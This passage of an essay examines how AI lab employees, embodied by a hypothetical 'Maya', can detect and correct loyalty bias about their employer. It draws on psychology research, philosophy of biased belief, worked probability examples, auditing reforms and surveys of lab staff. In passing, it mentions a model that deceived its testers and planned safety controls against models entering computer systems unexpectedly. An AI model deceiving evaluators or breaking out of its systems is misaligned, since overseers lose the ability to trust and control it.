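The technique can also backfire. Ballantyne quotes a warning from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and others that the more people try to consider the opposite, the more they may convince themselves they were right all along. This is probably because people who struggle to think of a tenth objection conclude that there aren't many good ones. Maya should probably look for only two strong objections to her view of the lab.

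Training in critical thinking may help more generally. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report encouraging results from a field experiment. But getting better at standard reasoning problems may not make a student fairer about an employer, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Another approach is to make people feel secure enough to accept bad news. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about something they value, such as their family or sense of humour, before reading evidence that threatens a belief. In early experiments, this seemed to make them more open to the evidence. Several research teams later tried such exercises on political attitudes and factual beliefs. In a joint 2022 article, Lyons and colleagues reported that the exercises consistently had little effect.

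Learning to tolerate unpleasant feelings did no better at reducing bias in a Danish study. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes three surveys by Filip Kiil of Copenhagen Business School in which more than 4,100 voters rated factual claims about immigration. In the first survey, people were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that suited their politics than one that didn't. Those who said they usually accepted their negative feelings were just as biased as the rest.

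In the second survey, Kiil used only true claims and attributed them to Denmark's national statistics office. Half the participants first listened to a recording that taught them to stop struggling against unpleasant sensations. They became more accepting of their feelings but no more willing to believe unwelcome facts. The third survey also found no benefit from emotional acceptance. People who habitually reinterpret stressful situations to feel better were, if anything, slightly less biased, although the theory predicted they would be more biased.

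Kiil's results count against the idea that people reject facts mainly to avoid feeling bad. They also fit the large replication of the dissonance experiment, in which the students who felt most uncomfortable weren't the ones who changed their minds most. But he studied one issue in one country, and his questions would have missed people who dodge a fact in the way Petrova mentions, by accepting it and deciding that it doesn't matter much. An engineer who agrees that a model deceived its testers but calls the test unrealistic would be doing something similar.

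Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that paying people for correct answers narrows the gap between American Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. This suggests that some people had been giving answers that favored their side instead of reporting what they believed. Payment is therefore better at revealing insincere answers than at correcting sincere bias. No one could pay Maya for being right about whether the lab makes the world safer, because there will never be an official answer to check hers against. She could still bet on smaller questions, such as whether the lab will keep a published commitment by a certain date, and check whether her errors are all in the same direction.

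### Lowering the cost of being wrong

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Leave a Line of Retreat" proposes that people work out how they would live with an unwelcome conclusion before they weigh the evidence for it. They imagine in detail that the conclusion is true, without having to believe it. This is meant to make the conclusion less frightening, so that they can consider it on its merits.

Maya might write down what she would do if she concluded the lab was doing harm. She could list three places that would hire her, work out how many months she could live on her savings, and draft what she would say to the friends she recruited. Unlike dividing her odds by a multiplier, this doesn't require her to know how biased she is. If the plan reduces what she stands to lose, it should also reduce her reason to distort the evidence.

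No published experiment seems to have tested the technique. The closest evidence, from Kiil's recording, is discouraging. The recording was also meant to make unwelcome facts easier to face, but it changed only how people felt about a threat, whereas savings and a job offer would change the threat itself. The plan would do less for Maya's social stakes, because preparing for her friends' anger wouldn't make it less likely.

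Researchers could test this technique fairly simply by randomly assigning employees of many companies to write a plan for leaving, a plan for their next year in the job, or something unrelated to work. The third group is needed because planning to stay could itself make people more defensive. Everyone would then rate the methods of an unfavourable report about their employer. If the employees who planned to leave rated the report as more credible than both other groups did, the technique would look useful, though writing about leaving might also put people in a critical mood.

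### When does a suspect cause count against a belief?

Even if Maya can't measure her bias, she might wonder whether she has to give up her good opinion of the lab because she is probably biased. Philosophers disagree about when the causes of a belief are a reason to doubt it.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts by distinguishing the causes of a belief from the grounds that justify it. Someone might believe that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both causes and justifies the belief. If an employee says she believes in the lab because her friends work there, she has named a cause that doesn't justify her belief. But she may also have good grounds for it, whatever caused it.

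White also doubts that discovering a suspect cause for a belief raises any special problem. According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), he thinks such discoveries worry us only because they draw attention to something else, such as disagreement with equally sensible people. He also warns against demanding that people prove their reliability without using any of the reasoning in question. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once, so the demand would lead to doubting everything.

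Vavova accepts the warning but thinks a weaker demand is reasonable. People must, as far as they can, lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means the reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. In her main example, a study participant is convinced by data in favour of pet therapy. The researchers then reveal that hidden cues had primed half the participants to misread the data. The participant can't conclude that they weren't in that half because pet therapy works and they believe it does, since that reasoning relies on the disputed belief.

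She applies this to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study more or less on a whim. He later noticed that his generation at Oxford mostly accepted a philosophical distinction that their peers at Harvard mostly rejected, though both groups had heard the same arguments. Since he thought the two universities equally good, he had reason to doubt that he had just been lucky in his choice.

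Maya's case could be much the same. Suppose she had offers from two equally large labs that seemed equally good, and chose the one in the nicer city. Suppose also that 80% of the staff at each lab think their own is the more responsible of the two. Whichever lab is more responsible, half of the people who favour their own lab are wrong, so the fact that Maya favours hers is no evidence that she is right. She needs other evidence, such as an outside inspection that found better safeguards at one of them. This argument applies only to comparisons between the labs, not to whether either makes the world safer, because both could, or neither.

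Ballantyne asks for more than Vavova does in one respect. He thinks people who know about the blind spot shouldn't trust their own claim to be unbiased unless they have independent support for it. He compares them to a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't help, because she would be using the same impaired mind, so she needs an oxygen detector.

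He describes an early experiment in which two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Onlookers saw that the pair had turned blue and could barely stand, so they let the air back in. One scientist, who thought he was fine, wrote an indignant note saying "some bastard has turned tap".

How much a particular lab employee should adjust their confidence depends largely on whether general research on bias gives them good reason to think they are mistaken. Vavova distinguishes an error that is merely possible from one that is probable. Given the experiments on group loyalty, people's judgments are probably somewhat distorted in favour of their own group, and nothing suggests that lab staff are exempt. So Maya should be somewhat less than 70% confident, but the research doesn't justify dropping to the bottom of her range.

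Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" in which learning that a belief has a suspect cause gives someone reason to worry about it, but not enough reason to give it up. Yarandi argues that this worry can still be a reason to act, for example by inquiring further. This fits Maya's situation better than a choice between keeping her belief and dropping it. If 66% and 37% are both defensible, another month reading the lab's critics could be more useful than another attempt to guess the multiplier.

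Vavova's principle has an awkward consequence in extreme cases. In her example, if everything Cohen believes rested on the disputed distinction, he would have nothing independent to judge from, and the principle wouldn't require him to change his mind. An employee who learned nearly everything they know about AI from colleagues would have few independent reasons for doubt, even though they may have the greatest need to doubt. They would still have ordinary knowledge of how people behave in groups, which is probably enough to start with.

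Ballantyne points out that institutions often handle bias through recusal, as when a journal editor lets someone else decide on a friend's article. Maya can do this for some decisions, for example by asking another team to decide whether to approve a friend's project. But she can't hand over the decision about whether to keep working at the lab. Christensen (2018) observes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that people often have no choice but to judge how well they themselves have reasoned.

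### Why colleagues' influence is hard to subtract

Maya can correct for her shares by imagining how someone who owns none would judge the same evidence. She can't correct for her ties to her colleagues this way, because much of her evidence about the lab comes from them.

Treating everything they tell her with more suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten good and ten bad things happen at the lab in a year. Each good one should multiply the odds that the lab does good by 1.5, and each bad one should divide them by 1.5, so together they cancel out. But her colleagues mention nine of the good ones and only four of the bad. If Maya started at 50%, her confidence will depend on how she treats their news:

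- If she takes it at face value, the five extra pieces of good news raise her confidence to 88%.
- If she gives every item half its proper weight, her confidence is still 73%.
- If she ignores it all, she stays at 50%. That is right this time, but she would also have stayed there if there had been fifteen good events and five bad ones.

Halving the weight of each item makes Maya less sure but doesn't change which way the evidence points, because the bad events she never heard about are still missing. To correct properly, she would have to know how often her colleagues leave things out, and they may not know this themselves. People may mention a successful test at lunch because it is pleasant to talk about, and keep quiet about a failed one to spare the person who ran it.

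Maya can do better by looking for complete records than by discounting what she hears. If the lab keeps a list of all its safety tests, she can read all of it. She could also ask colleagues specifically about failures, and might then hear about some of the six bad events they hadn't mentioned. Both methods work better for facts about tests than for broad opinions. If everyone at lunch assumes that a rival would be worse, she can't check that against her own lab's records.

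### Carlsmith's precautions

Carlsmith's plans before he joined Anthropic meet some of Wilson and Brekke's conditions better than others. He was clearly aware that he might become biased, and publishing his worries suggests that he was motivated to correct for it. He also had some idea of the direction of the bias. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be, so if his colleagues influenced him, he would probably become less worried.

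His earlier essays could help in estimating the size of the correction, which is the hardest part. Suppose an employee recorded 55% confidence in a lab before joining and now says 70%. Their odds have risen from 1.22 to 2.33, a factor of 1.91 that combines the effect of new evidence with the effect of the job. If the evidence alone justified multiplying their odds by 1.5, their confidence should now be 65%. If it justified lowering their odds by a fifth, their confidence should be 49%. This range is narrower than Maya's 37% to 66%, but someone still has to judge the evidence.

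He said less about control. Keeping his finances flexible so that he could afford to leave is practical, but it helps more with his financial stake than with friendship or pride. He also hoped to let his views change "without defensiveness or attachment", which is a good aim but doesn't explain how to do it.

He also wrote that he didn't intend to see himself as needing to defend Anthropic's conduct or stated views. This is sensible, because people who argue for a position tend to move towards it, but his job may make it difficult. He has since helped to write *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks its bet is worth making. That work involved putting the company's case into words, though it may have changed his views little, because he already thought the company was probably good for the world.

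His plan to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views addresses the biggest weakness of self-correction, because those people can bring him evidence and objections that his colleagues don't. They can argue with him about whether the race is wise, but because he can't show them confidential material, he still depends on his colleagues to tell him whether he has misread an internal test result.

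## What outsiders and institutions can do

Outsiders can't read internal test results. A journalist or job applicant mostly hears employees praise or criticise their lab, and has to decide how far to believe them. To do this, they need a rough idea of how often employees would say the same thing about a lab that did no good, but they don't need to know what any one employee is thinking.

### How much praise and criticism are worth

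Suppose a listener thinks a lab has a 50% chance of doing good. An unbiased employee would endorse the lab with probability 0.8 if it does good and 0.3 if it doesn't, and would criticise it whenever they didn't endorse it. An endorsement is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, times as likely if the lab does good. After hearing one, the listener multiplies their starting odds of 1 to 1 by this likelihood ratio and becomes about 73% confident that the lab does good.

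Now suppose loyalty turns half of the would-be critics into endorsers. At a lab that does good, half of the 20% who would have criticised it endorse it instead, which raises endorsement from 80% to 90%. At a lab that doesn't, half of the 70% who would have criticised it switch, which raises endorsement from 30% to 65%. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.65, or 1.38, and an endorsement raises the listener's confidence that the lab does good only from 50% to 58%.

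Loyalty makes criticism from staff rarer but doesn't make it weaker evidence against the lab. Suppose that without loyalty, 20% of staff would criticise a lab that does good and 70% would criticise one that doesn't. Criticism is then 3.5 times as likely if the lab doesn't do good. If loyalty halves both figures, to 10% and 35%, the ratio is still 3.5.

Some employees feel the opposite pressure, because they want the approval of the lab's critics. If this turned a fifth of would-be endorsers into critics, 36% of staff would criticise a lab that does good and 76% would criticise one that doesn't. Criticism would then be weaker evidence, because it would be only 2.11 times as likely at a lab that doesn't do good as at one that does. Endorsement would still be 2.67 times as likely at a lab that does good.

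| Pressure on employees | Ratio for an endorsement | Listener's confidence after it | Ratio for a criticism | Listener's confidence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 73% | 3.5 | 22% |
| Half of would-be critics endorse | 1.38 | 58% | 3.5 | 22% |
| A fifth of would-be endorsers criticise | 2.67 | 73% | 2.11 | 32% |
| Both | 1.25 | 56% | 1.58 | 39% |

The same statement can therefore deserve different weight depending on who says it. Zarkesh now doubts that Anthropic does good, so his praise for its recent sacrifices deserves more weight than identical praise from its press office.

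These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that loyalty converts the same share of would-be critics whether or not the lab does good. It might convert more of them at a good lab, where their case is weaker. If it converted 60% there and 40% at a bad lab, 8% and 42% would remain critics, a ratio of 5.25. If the conversion rates were reversed, because a lab with more to hide demands more loyalty, the ratio would be 2.33.

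The example also assumes that the listener picked the employee at random, but people rarely hear about resignations that way. Suppose each of a lab's 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of publicly denouncing it this year if the lab does good, and a 0.35% chance if it doesn't. The chance that at least one employee denounces it is then 63% in the first case and 97% in the second. A listener who learns only that somebody has done so should use a ratio of about 1.5, not 3.5. They would learn more from the number of critics. Praise has the same problem, since almost any company could find ten happy employees for a recruitment video.

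An employee's silence is weak evidence about whether a lab does good. Suppose 60% of staff would never discuss their employer in public. Of the rest, suppose 20% would be critics if the lab does good and 70% if it doesn't, and loyalty silences half of those critics while everyone else speaks. Then 64% of staff say nothing if the lab does good and 74% if it doesn't, so one employee's silence should lower a listener's confidence that the lab does good from 50% to about 46%.

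Employees who do speak may not be free to say everything. Carlsmith showed the announcement of his new job to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself. Vendrov says he focused on emotional moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He also changed some personal details and paraphrased conversations. Readers can't tell whether what he left out would make Anthropic look better or worse.

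### Ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

If ten employees endorsed a lab independently, each with the weakened ratio of 1.38, a listener who started at 50% should end at 96%. But colleagues hear the same news and arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Their endorsements count as roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where n is the number of colleagues and r is the correlation between any two people's errors.

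The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent estimates has variance v / n, where v is the variance of one estimate. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise.

| Correlation between colleagues' errors | What ten colleagues are worth |
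|---|---|
| 0 | 10 witnesses |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the ten endorsements should raise the listener's confidence to roughly 64%, not 96%. Adding more colleagues hardly helps, because even a thousand would count as only about two independent witnesses. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide exactly as much evidence as the ten, so a listener would do better to find one other person with different sources than to interview nine more members of the same team.

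The formula treats everyone as equally reliable and every pair as equally correlated. It was made for numerical estimates, not yes-or-no endorsements. It also concerns shared errors, and people can agree for other reasons. For example, ten engineers who each check the same code and find the same bug agree because the bug is there.

Nobody has published a value of r for lab staff, but Anthropic's employees share at least one powerful source of beliefs. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* account of Dario Amodei leading the company through essays, long memos in its chat system and twice-monthly talks to all staff. The newspaper credits these with establishing "a constellation of beliefs". An employee who repeats one of those beliefs may be passing on Amodei's judgement and adding little of their own.

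Critics aren't independent of one another either. Three former employees who have spent months talking to the same journalists and campaigners may provide little more evidence than one would.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

Financial regulators have long worried that auditors get too close to their clients. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A cooling-off period also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on the firm's audit of it within the past year.

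Some evidence from auditing suggests that rotation helps. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies whose lead auditors had to rotate. Auditors made companies correct their accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Weaker loyalty to the client could explain the improvement under the new partner, but not the one in the year before, when the old partner was as familiar with the client as ever. Departing partners may be more careful because they know a successor will soon read their files.

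A lab could copy this by moving safety reviewers between product teams every year or two and having each new reviewer recheck a sample of the previous one's approvals. The reviewers would lose some technical knowledge with every move. Rotation also wouldn't remove an attachment to the company as a whole, and in Bauer's experiment auditors favoured a client they had no long relationship with. Cooling-off periods would be harder to introduce, because many people qualified to evaluate a frontier lab have recently worked at one.

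Who pays an auditor may affect how truthfully the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

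Reuters reported in December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December (carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By the same date, the companies are to form internal monitoring teams and announce how they will introduce safety controls, including controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

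The pledges come from an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat used to do. They also "aim" to have an independent committee of their own board review whether they are complying.

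Such an auditor could still be very useful. It could check whether a control exists, whether it works and how many tests a model failed. If it published every failure, employees and outsiders would no longer depend on casual conversation to learn about them.

An audit of a lab's controls doesn't assess whether the lab speeds up a dangerous race, whether a rival would do worse in its place or whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Those are the judgements that loyalty and pride seem most likely to distort. A clean audit could even give employees a respectable reason to feel reassured about questions the auditor never examined. Evaluators also have to interpret what they find. Zarkesh welcomes Anthropic's decision to bring in evaluators, but expects that an agreement between labs to slow down would still involve "ambiguities and judgment calls".

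### Surveys, opponents and fixed rules

Managers could use an anonymous survey to learn about doubts that staff won't sign their names to. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed decades of studies that compared direct questions with techniques for hiding individual answers. Results from the two methods typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects the difference was close to zero. The studies mostly covered the general public, but the finding is a reason not to assume that most of a lab's staff are secretly appalled by their employer.

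Labs don't always offer anonymity. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, about how staff use AI, asks first for the respondent's name and later for their team and start date. That is reasonable for a survey about work habits, but employees would probably be more guarded if a form like this asked whether the company did harm. Removing the name might not make responses anonymous, since a team may have only one member who started in a given month.

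Outsiders and institutions could also set up an adversarial collaboration between people who disagree, like the project by Bowes and colleagues on political rigidity. The rival researchers each rated the possible measures alone before meeting to choose one. They then asked 2,012 people to rate political statements and sources of information, so they could drop any source that one side trusted much more than the other. A moderator who had not taken sides in the dispute or helped design the studies did all the analysis.

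The researchers chose not to agree beforehand on how large an effect would have to be to matter. When the difference between liberals and conservatives turned out to be tiny, someone who had predicted a difference could point out that there was one, and someone who had predicted none could say it was too small to matter. The project also demonstrated the method without testing whether it makes people less biased.

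Anthropic employees and the company's critics could adapt the procedure to test whether Anthropic's model releases make rivals hurry. They would choose sources that both sides trust and let a neutral analyst compare the rivals' release dates before and after Anthropic's. They should also agree in advance on what would count as a meaningful change, since a rival releasing a model three days early would be weak evidence.

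Regular contact with rival labs might counter employees' motive to think badly of them. Zarkesh's opinion of competitors softened as he met more of their staff. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact between social groups usually goes with less prejudice. However, employees who become less prejudiced against a rival company won't always judge it more accurately, because it may deserve some distrust.

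Contact also makes people from different labs less independent as witnesses. Suppose a listener hears from five employees at each of two labs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a lab and 0.1 between labs. Together, the ten give about as much information as 2.9 independent witnesses. If regular meetings raised the correlation between labs to 0.3, that number would fall to 2.2. The listener would benefit from the meetings only if they made each person noticeably more accurate.

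Labs can also decide before a crisis what they will do in one. Medical research offers an encouraging comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit in their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration stopped researchers from choosing that outcome after seeing which one had improved, though other changes over those years may also have contributed to the drop.

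A lab that names the test result that will make it stop training has similarly less room to reinterpret a bad result. But the lab can usually rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, whereas a trial's registration stays on a public record that the researchers don't control. A lab could partly fix this by promising that any loosening of its rules will apply only to models it starts training at least six months later. The delay could do harm if circumstances had made the old rule foolish, but at least the people weakening the rule wouldn't be doing so to get a particular model released.

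### Scoring employees' forecasts

Researchers could ask lab staff and outsiders to put probabilities on the same events, then compare their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an employee is 90% sure that their lab will publish a safety report on time and an outsider is 60% sure. The employee scores 0.01 and the outsider 0.16 if the lab meets the deadline, but they score 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't.

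Comparing total scores would be a mistake, though, because employees' inside knowledge can hide a bias. Suppose a lab introduces ten safeguards and five of them fail. Employees know which ones are weak, so they give those five a 40% chance of failing and the others 5%. Outsiders can't tell which are weak, so they give all ten a 50% chance. The employees score better, averaging 0.18 to the outsiders' 0.25, even though they expected only two or three failures and there were five. Listeners should therefore trust employees about which safeguards are weakest, but not about how safe the lab is overall.

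The researchers should therefore ask staff at two labs how many failures they expect at each company, and look at the direction of the errors. If each group expected too few failures at its own lab but about the right number at the other, the cause could be loyalty, pride or pay, but not general optimism.

This would take a lot of questions. If staff gave each of 20 events a 10% chance and five happened, a result at least that bad would occur by luck about 4% of the time, even if the 10% estimates were accurate. The evidence would be weaker still if one bad decision at the lab had caused several of the events. The forecasts would also have to stay sealed until the events were over, since an honest answer might reveal a secret. Staff should not forecast events that they can bring about.

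The same records would test Gao's impression that typical lab employees underpredict both progress and alarming failures. They couldn't directly test the belief that the lab makes the world better, which has no set date for checking it. But if a group has judged its employer too favorably on every question that could be checked, listeners have good reason to discount its opinion on the rest.

### What Anthropic's survey leaves open

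Anthropic has already compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. The survey *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

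The two polls differed in several ways. According to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll over four days in August. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel, and the polling company weighted their answers to match the adult population. Only the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out.

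None of this explains the gap between employees and the public. Even if 21% of the public had said "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them really thought the answer was yes, the public's figure would have been about 52%, far below the employees' 91%. Employees plainly do expect faster progress than other people, but the survey can't show why, because quite different causes would have produced the same 91%.

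| What might have happened | Staff who expected the discovery when they joined | Staff who expect it now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hired people who already expected it | 91% | 91% |
| The job changed people's minds | 60% | 91% |
| Of every 1,000 people hired, 120 of the 200 doubters left | 80% | 91% |

If the job did change people's minds, it might have done so by giving them better evidence. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults. According to Park, the researchers think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. They may be right, but employees who were copying their colleagues' enthusiasm could have given the same answers.

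Lab staff expect far more AI progress than the public does, but this gap also doesn't show which group is mistaken. Both groups' predictions could be too low, so Gao could still be right that lab staff underpredict progress. The question was about AI, not Anthropic, so the answers are almost no evidence of what employees believe about their employer.

### Surveying the same people again

Asking the same employees the same questions every year would help tell some of these histories apart. Anthropic already tracks its employees' output in a similar way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed individual employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools. They also found that Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of people for junior technical jobs. If a survey questioned whoever worked there each year, its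 results could therefore shift because the staff had changed, even if no employee had changed their mind.

Surveying the same employees each time also takes fewer people. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in employees' average confidence in the lab, on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. They need about 390 people in each survey if they question different people each time, but only about 80 if they question the same people and people's answers in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.8.

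The researchers would also need to question outsiders on the same dates. When the polling company repeated Anthropic's questions with a new sample of the public in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. If employees' expectations had also risen 5 points that month, that would not have been evidence that working at Anthropic affects what people expect.

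A survey that tracks employees' answers from year to year would need some way to identify them. A university could hold the list of names and give the company only averages for large groups. It should keep surveying people after they resign, because otherwise the study would lose doubters when they leave the company.

The two tests would be most useful together. Suppose a group of employees come to think better of their lab over two years. If their forecasts about the lab also become more accurate, they have probably learned something that outsiders should want to know. If their forecasts get worse, and all the new errors favour the lab, the job has probably distorted their judgement.
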